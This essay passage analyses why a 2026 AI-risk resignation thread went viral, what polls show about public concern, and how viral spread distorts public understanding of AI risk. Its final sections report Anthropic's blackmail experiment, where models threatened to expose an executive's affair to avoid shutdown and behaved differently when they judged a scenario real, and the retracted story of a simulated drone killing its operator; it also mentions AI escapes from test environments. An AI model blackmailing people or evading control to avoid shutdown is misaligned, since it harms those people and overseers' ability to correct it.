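The second factor means that views grew much faster than reposts. Likely reasons are that X recommended Coxon's post to strangers and that accounts with very large followings shared it. The wording may still have mattered. Sharma's early viewers probably included many people who already cared about AI safety, and repost rates usually fall when a post reaches people who don't follow the subject. X may have recommended Coxon's post because viewers replied to it or spent longer reading it, and published counts don't include reading time.

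### How much luck would it take?

If luck matters, similar warnings released under similar conditions should reach audiences of very different sizes, and even well-placed observers should fail to predict which one will spread. Newton, who covers AI for a living and had written about OpenAI's warnings that same day, says Coxon's post made little impression on him at first. Lambert believes nobody involved, including Coxon, knew it would spread so far. This surprise is only weak evidence of luck, because forecasters may also miss visible signs, such as the public's mood.

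The estimates from forecasting studies give a sense of scale. They suggest that luck accounts for 15% to 40% of the variance in reach. Suppose that a typical warning from an insider gets 6.1 million views, as Leike's did, and that log₁₀(reach) has a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how often luck would lift one warning to Coxon's level, 28 times higher:

| | Luck is 40% of variance | Luck is 15% of variance |
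|---|---|---|
| Typical reach stays at 6.1 million | 1 release in 90 | 1 release in 10,000 |
| Events have raised typical reach tenfold | 1 release in 4 | 1 release in 8 |

Any particular warning was therefore unlikely to spread this far by luck alone. If there had been ninety similar warnings since 2023, however, one spreading this far would be unremarkable under the higher estimate, and people would naturally have written about that one. The combination in the second row is much more likely. The tenfold increase is invented, and the true figure could be twofold or thirtyfold, but moderately better circumstances and moderate luck can together produce a gap that neither would easily produce alone. Coxon's more alarming wording would further reduce the luck needed.

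Some of the proposed explanations are also forms of luck. The rerun test fixes everything up to release, including the text, the exclusive, the summer's news and the state of public opinion. It doesn't fix Hubinger's decision to reply, which came 83 minutes later. If he had been asleep or on a flight, or had decided that replying would get him into trouble, the same post, released under the same conditions, would have lacked its most important endorsement. Commentators who credit Hubinger therefore don't necessarily disagree with those who credit chance.

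Lichtenberg suggests that an early post may become visible enough to start an information cascade because of the platform's ranking or which accounts happened to share it first. In that case, the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that his warning was more credible than Sharma's or Hinton's. However, the view count does not show whether people were copying one another, since people can view a post without deciding to agree with it.

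### Two other hits from early 2026

In February 2026, the same month Sharma resigned, the AI investor Matt Shumer published an essay on X about the speed of AI progress, called "Something Big Is Happening". It got well over 100 million views, according to *AI could kill all humans!* (Stewartson, 2026), a hostile commentary that calls the essay "spooky" and says Shumer wrote it with a chatbot. As a critic, Stewartson had little reason to exaggerate the essay's success.

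Shumer's essay passed 100 million views without several of the things that might explain Coxon's reach. Shumer was not resigning from a laboratory, so he had no shares to give up and no colleagues to confirm an inside account. He also wrote months before the escapes of the summer. These factors may still matter for warnings about extinction, which was not the essay's main subject. The essay got about a hundred times as many views as Sharma's post, which was also worried about AI and appeared on the same platform in the same month. Public opinion about data centers can't explain that gap.

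The other hit was Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and reply to one another. It briefly dominated conversation about AI in early 2026, and some people took the agents' posts about philosophy and humanity as signs of an inner life. Researchers such as the sociologist Chris Bail had tried related ideas before but attracted far less attention. Card's *Moltbook as Totemic Schelling Point* calls the excitement overblown and tries to explain the difference in attention with a model of "media storms", news stories that people can't avoid. The model comes from a book he wrote with Amber Boydstun, Jill Lauer and Noah Smith.

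The model has three parts, named after the things a fire needs. Heat is the event and how newsworthy it is, fuel is the background that makes it seem relevant, and oxygen is the extra attention from the media and other prominent sources. For Moltbook, the heat was the launch and the arrival of users, the fuel was recent progress on AI agents, and the oxygen came from famous people who promoted it. Card thinks the storm would probably not have happened if any one of the three had been missing, and that this helps explain why the earlier projects went unnoticed.

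Coxon's case fits the model easily. His resignation was the heat, the escapes and the hostility to AI companies were the fuel, and Hubinger, the newspapers and the senators supplied the oxygen. Sharma had similar heat with less fuel. But the fit is partly circular, because attention from prominent people is a large part of what spreading widely means, and the model doesn't explain why they chose one message over another. The July letter had both heat and fuel, and its organisers could not have used the model to predict that it would get less oxygen than a resignation six weeks later. The model would be more useful for forecasting if somebody measured fuel before a message appeared, for example from polls and the volume of recent news.

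Card also thinks the concept of a media storm doesn't capture two features of the Moltbook episode. Most people talked about it because everyone else was, and the details mattered less than what people could read into them. He calls such a thing a "totemic Schelling point". A Schelling point is a choice people converge on without arranging it, such as an obvious landmark where two separated friends might both go to wait.

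Coxon's thread had some of the same openness. It contained a frightening claim and few specifics, so campaigners for a pause, critics of the companies' power and people who suspected a marketing stunt could all use it to make their own arguments. That may have helped it spread, and would explain why the vagueness Forlini criticised did it no obvious harm. But Sharma's letter was even vaguer and got only about a million views.

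## Does reaching millions change what people believe about AI?

Coxon's thread had 169 million views within five days, but a view means only that a post appeared on a screen. A warning changes something only if people complete four steps, and many drop out at each one. They must notice the warning (exposure), come to think the danger is more likely or more serious (belief), rank that danger above other problems (priority), and then vote, donate, sign a petition or write to a politician because of the warning (action).

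Some opinion polls found more concern about AI after the thread than in earlier years. The increase was mainly among people on the left, and the polls can't show that the thread caused it.

### How big a shift would a poll notice?

The direct effect of a viral post on a national poll is the product of two shares:

change in the poll = share of adults exposed × share of those who change their answer

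Suppose each person who saw Coxon's thread saw it four times, and half of them were American adults. That would be 21 million people, or about 8% of the country's adults. If one in ten of them became concerned about AI for the first time, which would take a very persuasive post, the share of American adults concerned about AI would rise by 0.8 percentage points.

A typical online poll of 1,100 people has a margin of error of about 3.8 points, so two such polls must differ by more than five points before the difference is likely to be real. The thread alone could cause a change that large only if two-thirds of its American viewers changed their answer. If news coverage reached 60% of adults, only one in eleven of them would have to change theirs. The thread could therefore persuade some people without the polls showing it, and a jump in the polls would probably be due more to the coverage,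 or to the events behind it, than to the thread.

A poll comparing people who saw the thread with people who didn't would partly measure differences in concern that existed before it, because X tends to show posts about AI to people already interested in the subject. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov found that 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

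### The same question, asked again

The most useful evidence comes from polls that repeat a question word for word. The longest series on extinction starts with YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), which asked how worried people were that AI might cause "the end of the human race". YouGov asked again that November. The later figures come from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* and YouGov's *AI* (2026).

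| When | Very or somewhat concerned | People asked |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 |
| November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | 1,099 |

Concern fell by ten points and then returned to its starting level, all before Coxon resigned. Leike's thread, Sharma's letter and Shumer's essay appeared during that period.

YouGov next reported on the question in September 2026, in *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. It found that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while conservatives had gone from 45% to 44%. The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to be chance, since sampling error would rarely produce a difference of more than about ten points even if each poll included only 300 liberals.

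It is much harder to say when liberals became more worried. If they are a quarter of adults, their rise adds about five points to the national figure, roughly the smallest change that polls of 1,100 people can detect. Much of that rise could have happened before April 2026 without showing up in the national total. The three years also included a change of president and the escapes of AI models from their test environments in the summer.

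Two other YouGov reports from September point to a recent rise in concern about AI. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll for The Economist on 18–21 September. *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after a week of warnings in the news.

Quinnipiac University's polls suggest otherwise. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released three weeks after Coxon's thread, the figure was 53%. Coxon's thread came too late to have caused the earlier rise, but Shumer's essay, which appeared the month before the March poll, could have contributed.

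Both sets of polls could be right. Quinnipiac's repeated question is about daily life, and someone who has become afraid of extinction may still expect AI to be useful at work. But the thread did not noticeably worsen people's general opinion of AI.

It is not known whether any rise in September lasted. In the latest survey, conducted on 9–13 October for ABC News and The Washington Post, Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad for society. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that 17% answered "extremely bad" and 2% "extremely good". YouGov does not seem to have repeated its extinction question since September. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked random samples the same core questions about AI in February–March and June–July 2026, so a third round could provide a cleaner test of what changed after the summer.

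### Why different polls don't make a trend

Newspapers reported much higher figures in September. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared eight days after the thread. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published the same day, reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned about human survival.

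The 28-point gap between YouGov's 45% in April and Quinnipiac's 73% half a year later probably overstates the change in opinion. YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially threaten human survival". More people will worry that something could be a threat than that it will kill everyone. YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 18% chose, whereas only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Leaving out YouGov's unsure respondents raises its figure to 54%.

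The two pollsters also find people differently, with Quinnipiac phoning random numbers and YouGov selecting respondents from a panel that anyone can join. Roser left such opt-in panels out of his comparison because they can produce large errors. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% in the Pew Research Center's randomly recruited panel. Changes in YouGov's results over time are therefore more trustworthy than the percentages themselves, provided that any bias in its panel stays about the same.

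Comparing other pairs of polls would produce a false trend in the opposite direction, a sharp fall in belief in the danger. In April 2023, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. In May and June 2026, 27% of voters told The Argument, a US magazine, that extinction from AI was likely.

The word "concerned" also doesn't show how likely people think extinction is. A person who puts the chance at 1% may be very concerned because the outcome would be so bad, and someone who thinks extinction is likely but centuries away may not be concerned at all. Quinnipiac's 73% is therefore compatible with The Argument's 27%. YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), a British question from 10 September, asked instead whether the prospect was realistic.

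Other polls from the same weeks covered the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), a survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what US companies should do, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative. These polls agree about where opinion stood in September, but polls taken at one time can't show whether it had changed.

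### A flat line that hides a swap

The best long series on general attitudes comes from the Pew Research Center (2026), which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% by August 2023 and has barely moved since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

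The only big jump in Pew's figure came in the eight months after the release of ChatGPT. Hinton's warning and two widely reported open letters about the dangers of AI came out in the same months, so Pew's data can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of a new product that millions of people were trying. The figure has not changed since then, despite several hugely popular messages about AI. However, Pew's latest survey predates Coxon's thread, and its question does not mention extinction.

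The national figure has stayed at about 52%, but there have been large shifts among Republicans and Democrats. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) notes that in 2021 and 2023 Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned. By 2025 the parties were level, and by June 2026 Democrats were seven points ahead, a total shift of about 22 points. Concern has also grown among young people. Pew Research Center found in the June data that 55% of adults under 30 were mainly concerned, the first time a majority had said so.

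| Question | When | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Tech Brew, from Pew) | 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Roser, from Pew) | June 2026 | 56% | 49% |
| Risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 18–21 September 2026 | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too quickly (Labow) | 24–28 September 2026 | 76% | 54% |

The September gaps are wider, but they come from different questions, so they don't show that the thread divided the parties further. The parties had begun to split well before the thread. When YouGov asked in February and March 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the two parties had similar views of AI companies in 2024 but very different ones by May 2026, and links this change to the new administration's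 support for the industry.

Party leaders may have affected opinion about AI more than any viral post has. That would fit the experiment by Macy and colleagues, in which the side a party took on an unfamiliar issue could depend on which of its supporters spoke first. Republicans could easily have remained the more worried party. Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders both took Coxon's thread seriously within two days, which gave it an unusually good chance of avoiding a partisan reception. Yet conservatives were no more worried about extinction in September 2026 than in 2023.

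### Many worry, but few put it first

In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters also put AI among their two most important issues. Even if all of them thought extinction likely, 78% of the voters who thought so would have named two other issues as more important. Many of the 6% may have been thinking about jobs or data centers, which would make that share higher.

How highly people prioritize AI depends heavily on whether they have to choose between problems. According to Labow, about eight in ten Americans think the government should treat keeping AI under human control as a priority. In a 2023 poll of voters, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People could agree with either statement without giving up another cause. AI ranks low when they have to compare it with other problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*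 (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, who put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

People who think extinction likely may believe that it is far off or that voting won't help. Others may give survey answers that they never act on. The Argument's staff warn against assuming that AI will stay a low priority for voters. One pointed out that until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, polls gave little sign of how much its end would hurt Republicans. Another feared that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters. The poll also predates the summer's escapes and Coxon's thread, so the 6% may be out of date.

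People can support AI regulation without fearing extinction. In YouGov's survey of March–April 2026, 75% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 45% were concerned about extinction, so at least 30% wanted more regulation without that concern. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. A campaign for such standards may gain little by persuading more people that AI could kill everyone, and more by persuading people who already support the standards to treat the issue as urgent.

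### Testing messages on people

Polls taken around a viral post can't isolate its effect, but experiments can compare messages directly. Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Two of the researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI. The test used three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

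The test used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Choosing this way forces people to make trade-offs, whereas a rating scale lets them call everything important. A message scores zero if people pick it as the most compelling about as often as the least compelling.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall, and lowest or second-lowest among most groups. Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and care less about dangers they can't connect to their own lives.

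The test measures which messages people prefer, and people may prefer a message that doesn't change their minds. It has no control group and no question about AI before or after. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One badly received message, in the voice of a person whose AI therapist had made them doubt reality, lowered the average for mental health to well below zero. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero.

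It is also doubtful that the preferred messages lead to action. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared about jobs but seldom connected their own employment with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The finding that existential risk scores low is still useful, because it came from a broad sample and held for most groups.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured attendees' beliefs about AI risk. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. He then spent 35 minutes responding to arguments and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and 13 minutes taking questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after.

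Participants twice estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times.

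| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' estimates changed most, which is encouraging for anyone trying to reach people who have never heard the arguments. But the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and its starting estimate was three times the 16% average among AI researchers in a 2023 survey. There was no control group, and some people may have felt they were expected to give a higher answer. Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 did not answer the second, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the true effect was smaller. The speaker also co-wrote the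 study. Most importantly for the link with viral posts, the second survey came straight after the event, and there was no later follow-up.

In 2016, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to measure whether changes in belief about AI risk last. He randomly assigned volunteers among his readers to different essays on the subject, questioned them before and after, and contacted them again about a month later. The essays made people more concerned, and part of the effect lasted. But his readers were used to long arguments about AI, so the result is weak evidence about people who scroll past a warning in a few seconds.

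### How loosely reach and persuasion are linked

Reach and persuasion are weakly linked partly because they depend on different people. A message test averages the responses of everyone who takes part, whereas a post spreads through the few who share it. Coxon's thread had about one repost for every 1,030 views. Viewers who disliked or ignored it barely affected its spread, as long as a tiny minority felt strongly enough to share it. This is how a theme that came last in the Seismic Foundation's test could produce a thread with 169 million views eleven months later. For the same reason, a message about jobs that most people find compelling might not spread at all.

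Reach can still make up for weak persuasion. If 42 million people saw Coxon's thread and it made one in a thousand more worried, that would be 42,000 people. At the Harvard event, 29 people raised their estimates and 6 lowered them, a net gain of 23, so it would take about 1,800 such events to reach 42,000. National polls could not distinguish that effect from a rate of one in a hundred thousand, or 420 people, because both numbers are too small to detect.

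A randomised experiment could show whether reading Coxon's thread changes many people's minds or hardly any, and whether the change lasts. Researchers could show the thread to a random half of 4,000 people and an unrelated thread to the other half, then ask everyone YouGov's extinction question immediately and again a month later. This design would usually detect an effect of four or five percentage points, but it would miss an effect on one reader in a thousand. Nobody seems to have published such a test of any of the warnings that went viral.

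A warning can also affect policy without changing public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public ranks an issue low, officials and organised interests largely decide what happens. Members of Congress responded to Coxon's thread within two days, before any poll could have measured voters' reactions. They may have taken the size of the audience as a sign of public concern, although the thread could have drawn 169 million views without changing most viewers' opinions.

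## How does viral spread distort public understanding of AI risk?

Few people read research on AI risk, so most of what the public knows about it comes from the small number of messages that spread widely. Those messages can mislead people even if everyone who writes and shares them is sincere. If a message's reach depends mostly on luck, the public sees a few warnings picked nearly at random and may never hear some of the arguments. If reach depends on appeal, and appealing warnings tend to be less accurate, the public sees a selection biased toward the less accurate ones.

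### Random errors and biased ones

A simple model shows how large each distortion could be. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI warnings. Suppose people release *n* messages whose appeal and accuracy both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of *r* between them. Appeal accounts for a share *s* of the variance in reach, and the rest comes from things unrelated to accuracy, such as luck. Measured in standard deviations from the average, with reach on a logarithmic scale,

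reach = √*s* × appeal + √(1 − *s*) × everything else

The correlation between reach and accuracy is then *r* × √*s*. The message with the greatest reach is on average *m* standard deviations above the mean, where *m* is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve. Its expected accuracy is therefore

*r* × √*s* × *m*

For 100 messages, *m* is 2.51. If *r* is −0.2 and *s* is 0.5, the most viewed message is on average 0.35 standard deviations less accurate than a typical one. That message is less accurate than average about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if appeal had no effect on reach.

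| Share of variance in reach due to appeal (*s*), with *r* = −0.2 | Accuracy of the most viewed of 100 messages | Accuracy of the most viewed of 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | average | average |
| 0.1 | 0.16 below | 0.24 below |
| 0.5 | 0.35 below | 0.54 below |
| 1 | 0.50 below | 0.77 below |

The row for 0.1 is probably the most realistic, because forecasters who know only a post's text can predict 5% to 20% of the variance. Luck reduces the bias in this model, so a platform that ranked posts perfectly by appeal would remove the luck and make the most viewed warnings less accurate.

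The bias also extends beyond the most widely seen message. If reach is lognormal with a standard deviation of 1 in log₁₀, as in the earlier illustrations, and *s* is 0.5, the average view is of a message 0.33 standard deviations less accurate than a typical one.

Luck adds random error to the bias from appeal. Suppose the public's impression rests on ten warnings picked at random. Their average accuracy will typically differ from the average of all warnings by about 0.3 standard deviations, which is as large as the bias, but it is as likely to be too high as too low. An argument that appears in one warning out of ten will be missing from all ten 35% of the time. These errors shrink as people see more viral warnings over the years, while the bias stays the same because appeal keeps affecting which warnings spread.

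All of this depends on the sign of *r*. If people prefer to share warnings that experts vouch for, *r* could be positive. The most viewed warnings would then be more accurate than average, and luck would reduce that advantage.

### Does false news spread further?

The best-known evidence that *r* is negative comes from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018). The study covered about 126,000 cascades of Twitter posts from 2006 to 2017, each spreading a story that at least one of six fact-checking organisations had investigated. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

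The people who spread false stories had fewer followers and were less active, so their audiences don't explain the gap. After adjusting for such differences, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that false stories were 70% more likely to be reposted than true ones. False stories also differed more from the posts users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. Novelty may therefore explain the extra sharing, though the data can't prove it.

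Fact-checkers might pick unusual rumours, so three students independently checked 13,240 more cascades that no fact-checker had covered. The results were nearly the same. However, the study compared single cascades, and a story can have many. True stories were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 cascades, so they may spread better overall than they do in single cascades.

Vosoughi and colleagues also found that false stories passed through longer chains of people. Juul and Ugander's *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) attributes nearly all of this difference to cascade size, because false stories spread in larger cascades, and larger cascades tend to have longer chains. According to Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), nobody could tell a true story from a false one by how it spread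 if both had reached 100 people.

This result does not remove the gap in sharing between true and false stories. Suppose a true story has a reproduction number (R) of 0.5 and a false one has an R 70% higher, at 0.85. By the earlier formula, each person who sees the true story from its source leads to a total audience of 2, and each person who sees the false one leads to 6.7. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) also found that false rumours drew more reposts even after controlling for cascade size.

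A 70% gap also helps to check the invented value of *r*. If half of all messages were false, and appeal had the variance assumed in the first section (0.2 in log₁₀ reach), the gap would correspond to a correlation of about −0.26. So −0.2 is a reasonable guess for fact-checked rumours.

The difference in how far false and true news spread may be a poor guide to how AI warnings spread. Fact-checkers can determine whether an event happened, but not whether AI will cause extinction within ten years. Distortions of AI risk are also more often exaggerations of real findings than inventions. No study has measured how much further an exaggerated account of an AI experiment spreads than a careful one.

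Ugander pointed to a simple way to weaken the link between falsehood and sharing. When psychologists asked people to consider whether a story was accurate before sharing it, this reduced the spread of false news but not of true news. In the selection model, this would raise *r* towards zero.

### What ranked feeds favour

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how ranking by predicted reactions changes the posts people see on Twitter. For each of 806 users, they collected the top ten posts in the ranked feed and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about each post.

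Ranked posts expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than posts in the chronological feed, so the average ranked post was angrier than roughly two-thirds of the chronological ones. They also expressed more anxiety (0.23) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking favoured. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same posts by what users said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell, but users may have seen more posts they already agreed with.

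The study measured emotion rather than accuracy, but it suggests that an angry or frightening AI warning has an advantage over a calm one with the same content. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarises a seven-week field experiment in which X's ranked feed favoured political activists over traditional news outlets. The opinions of users who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative, but those of users who switched away from it showed no comparable change, so some effects of a feed may last after people stop using it.

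Part of X's ranking system has been public since 2023. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt it and simulated posts from the 2024 US election. The system predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results. In the 2023 version a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes.

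Li and Gao compared posts with the same total engagement, some linking to low-credibility websites and others to high-credibility ones. Replies made up 33% of the replies, reposts and quotes on the low-credibility posts, and 46% on the high-credibility posts. Because a post's score adds all types of engagement together, many quick reposts can make up for a lack of replies. Li and Gao propose holding back a post until the software predicts enough replies and quotes. In their simulation, this cut the share of exposure going to low-credibility posts by up to 8% without reducing engagement.

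On average, the rebuilt software gave high-credibility posts a higher score than low-credibility ones (4.42 against 3.94), because people replied to them more. Their results therefore do not show that X favours low-credibility posts. Those posts had an advantage only when the software was compared with a rule that required replies. Such a rule would also do little to limit the spread of frightening AI warnings, since people argue about them at length and an angry sceptic's reply counts as much as a thoughtful one.

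Changing feeds may do little to change beliefs. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. Five alternative rankings reduced hostility between party supporters by an average of 0.03 standard deviations and had no effect on how much people knew about the news. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and the effect might be larger if a platform changed the feed for everyone.

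### Repetition as evidence

Hearing the same claim many times can also distort public understanding. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) builds on the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging an event to be more likely when examples come easily to mind. In an availability cascade, people repeat a claim, which makes it seem more plausible, so more people repeat it. Some join in because they take other people's apparent belief as evidence, and others because agreeing wins approval or avoids trouble.

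Repetition can make a claim seem better supported than it is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Someone who thinks a claim has a 5% chance of being true sees ten friends share it. If each friend had separate evidence that raised the odds by half, she should now put the chance at 75%. But if all ten are repeating one post, she has only one such piece of evidence and should put it at 7%. Kuran and Sunstein think people allow for this repetition, but not enough. If she counts the ten shares as three separate pieces of evidence, she arrives at 15%, about twice what she should.

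Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside an old chemical waste dump. In the late 1970s, newspapers reported levels of the poison dioxin 250 to 5,000 times what the government considered safe, and commentators compared the case to the Vietnam War. They consider the scare excessive, and imagine a resident who at first thinks her neighbours are overreacting. As the story grows, she meets fewer people who share her doubts, reads fewer sceptical articles, and begins to wonder what she has missed. They call this disappearance of doubt an "unavailability cascade".

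People who try to start such cascades are called "availability entrepreneurs". They pick striking incidents, attach them to painful memories and pass selected information to journalists. Many believe what they say, partly because they spend their time with others who believe it. This is a fairly good description of part of the movement that warns about AI, and it also describes the industry groups that blame "doomers" for public mistrust.

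In this theory, the claim that spreads can be true. Kuran and Sunstein give the example of a society in which global warming is serious but people who say so are treated as fanatics. Many worried people keep quiet, and a loud campaign can let them speak honestly. Lichtenberg makes the same point about Coxon's post, and adds that a cascade can also make people seem to agree more than they do.

Private surveys taken before a message spreads can show whether people are copying other people's worries or voicing ones they already had. In the 2023 survey mentioned earlier, AI researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of human power at 16% on average, so the insiders who spoke up in September 2026 were probably expressing beliefs that were already common in their field. The public's case is less clear, because polls show that concern rose among liberals but not when or why.

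Sceptics also remained easy to find. Hank Green, a popular science presenter who made a paid video with the campaign group ControlAI, told The Washington Post that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to expect AI to kill everyone. Sceptics had not fallen silent in the way Kuran and Sunstein describe, though they still could in smaller groups, such as the staff of one company or the followers of one account, where Kuran and Sunstein think such cascades are common.

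### The blackmail experiment

Research on AI risk often loses its qualifications as people retell it. In 2025 Anthropic put its model Claude Opus 4 in charge of email at a fictional company. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the emails revealed that the company was about to shut the model down and that Kyle Johnson, the executive responsible, was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

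Space Daily's *Claude tried to blackmail its testers in 96% of trials* (2026) has a headline that contradicts its own text, in which the target is a fictional engineer and not a tester. Gadget Review's *Claude Learned Blackmail From Hollywood* tells readers that the threat to expose personal secrets "actually happened". Someone who knew only the headlines would miss most of the following:

- The company, the executive and the affair were invented.
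- The researchers designed the scenario so that harmful behaviour was the only way for the model to avoid replacement or reach its goal, as Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* explains.
- The instructions told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions, and the researchers had adjusted their prompts until they produced the behaviour.
- The 96% comes from one model in one version of the test.
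- Anthropic knew of no such case in real use, where AI agents usually needed a person's approval to send an email.

Some of the omitted details make the findings more worrying. Models from every developer that Anthropic tested behaved this way in at least some cases, often after direct instructions not to. In a version where Claude first had to judge whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it concluded that it was real and 6.5% of the time when it concluded that it was a test. Zvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* quotes these figures from the research team's summary. They are evidence against the common dismissal that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction, although what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour.

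Some journalists kept the caveats. Fortune (2025) called the experiment "highly engineered" and quoted Anthropic's point that real deployments offer models better options. Edwards (2025), in *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, went further and blamed sensational coverage for presenting design flaws as deliberate cunning. But Drew Spartz's hit video about the experiment had "murder" in its title. He took the word from an extreme scenario, also in Anthropic's paper, where a model's choice could lead to someone's death.

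The experiment still has value despite its artificial set-up. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends tests of this kind, and car makers learn from staged crashes. The distortion comes from reporting a test of what could go wrong as a real incident. By September 2026 AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, which is much better evidence of danger outside the laboratory than the blackmail test.

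Retellings can also be out of date. In May 2026 Anthropic attributed the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to survive. Gadget Review reports that newer models, trained partly on positive stories about AI, no longer blackmail anyone in the test. Someone reading Space Daily's article, which a discussion site reposted in August 2026, could easily think the 96% figure describes current models. If Anthropic's explanation is right, popular stories about murderous AI may also contribute slightly to the behaviour they warn about, since companies train models on text from the internet.

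### The drone that killed its operator

The story of a rogue military drone was wrong from the start. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing, described a simulation at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In it, an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites but needed a human operator's permission to strike. Because the operator sometimes refused, the drone killed the operator. When its trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to stop it.

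The society published this in a summary of the conference, and news sites around the world repeated it within days. Some headlines left out that the drone was simulated. An Air Force spokesperson then denied that any such simulation had taken place. Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke", that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run it.

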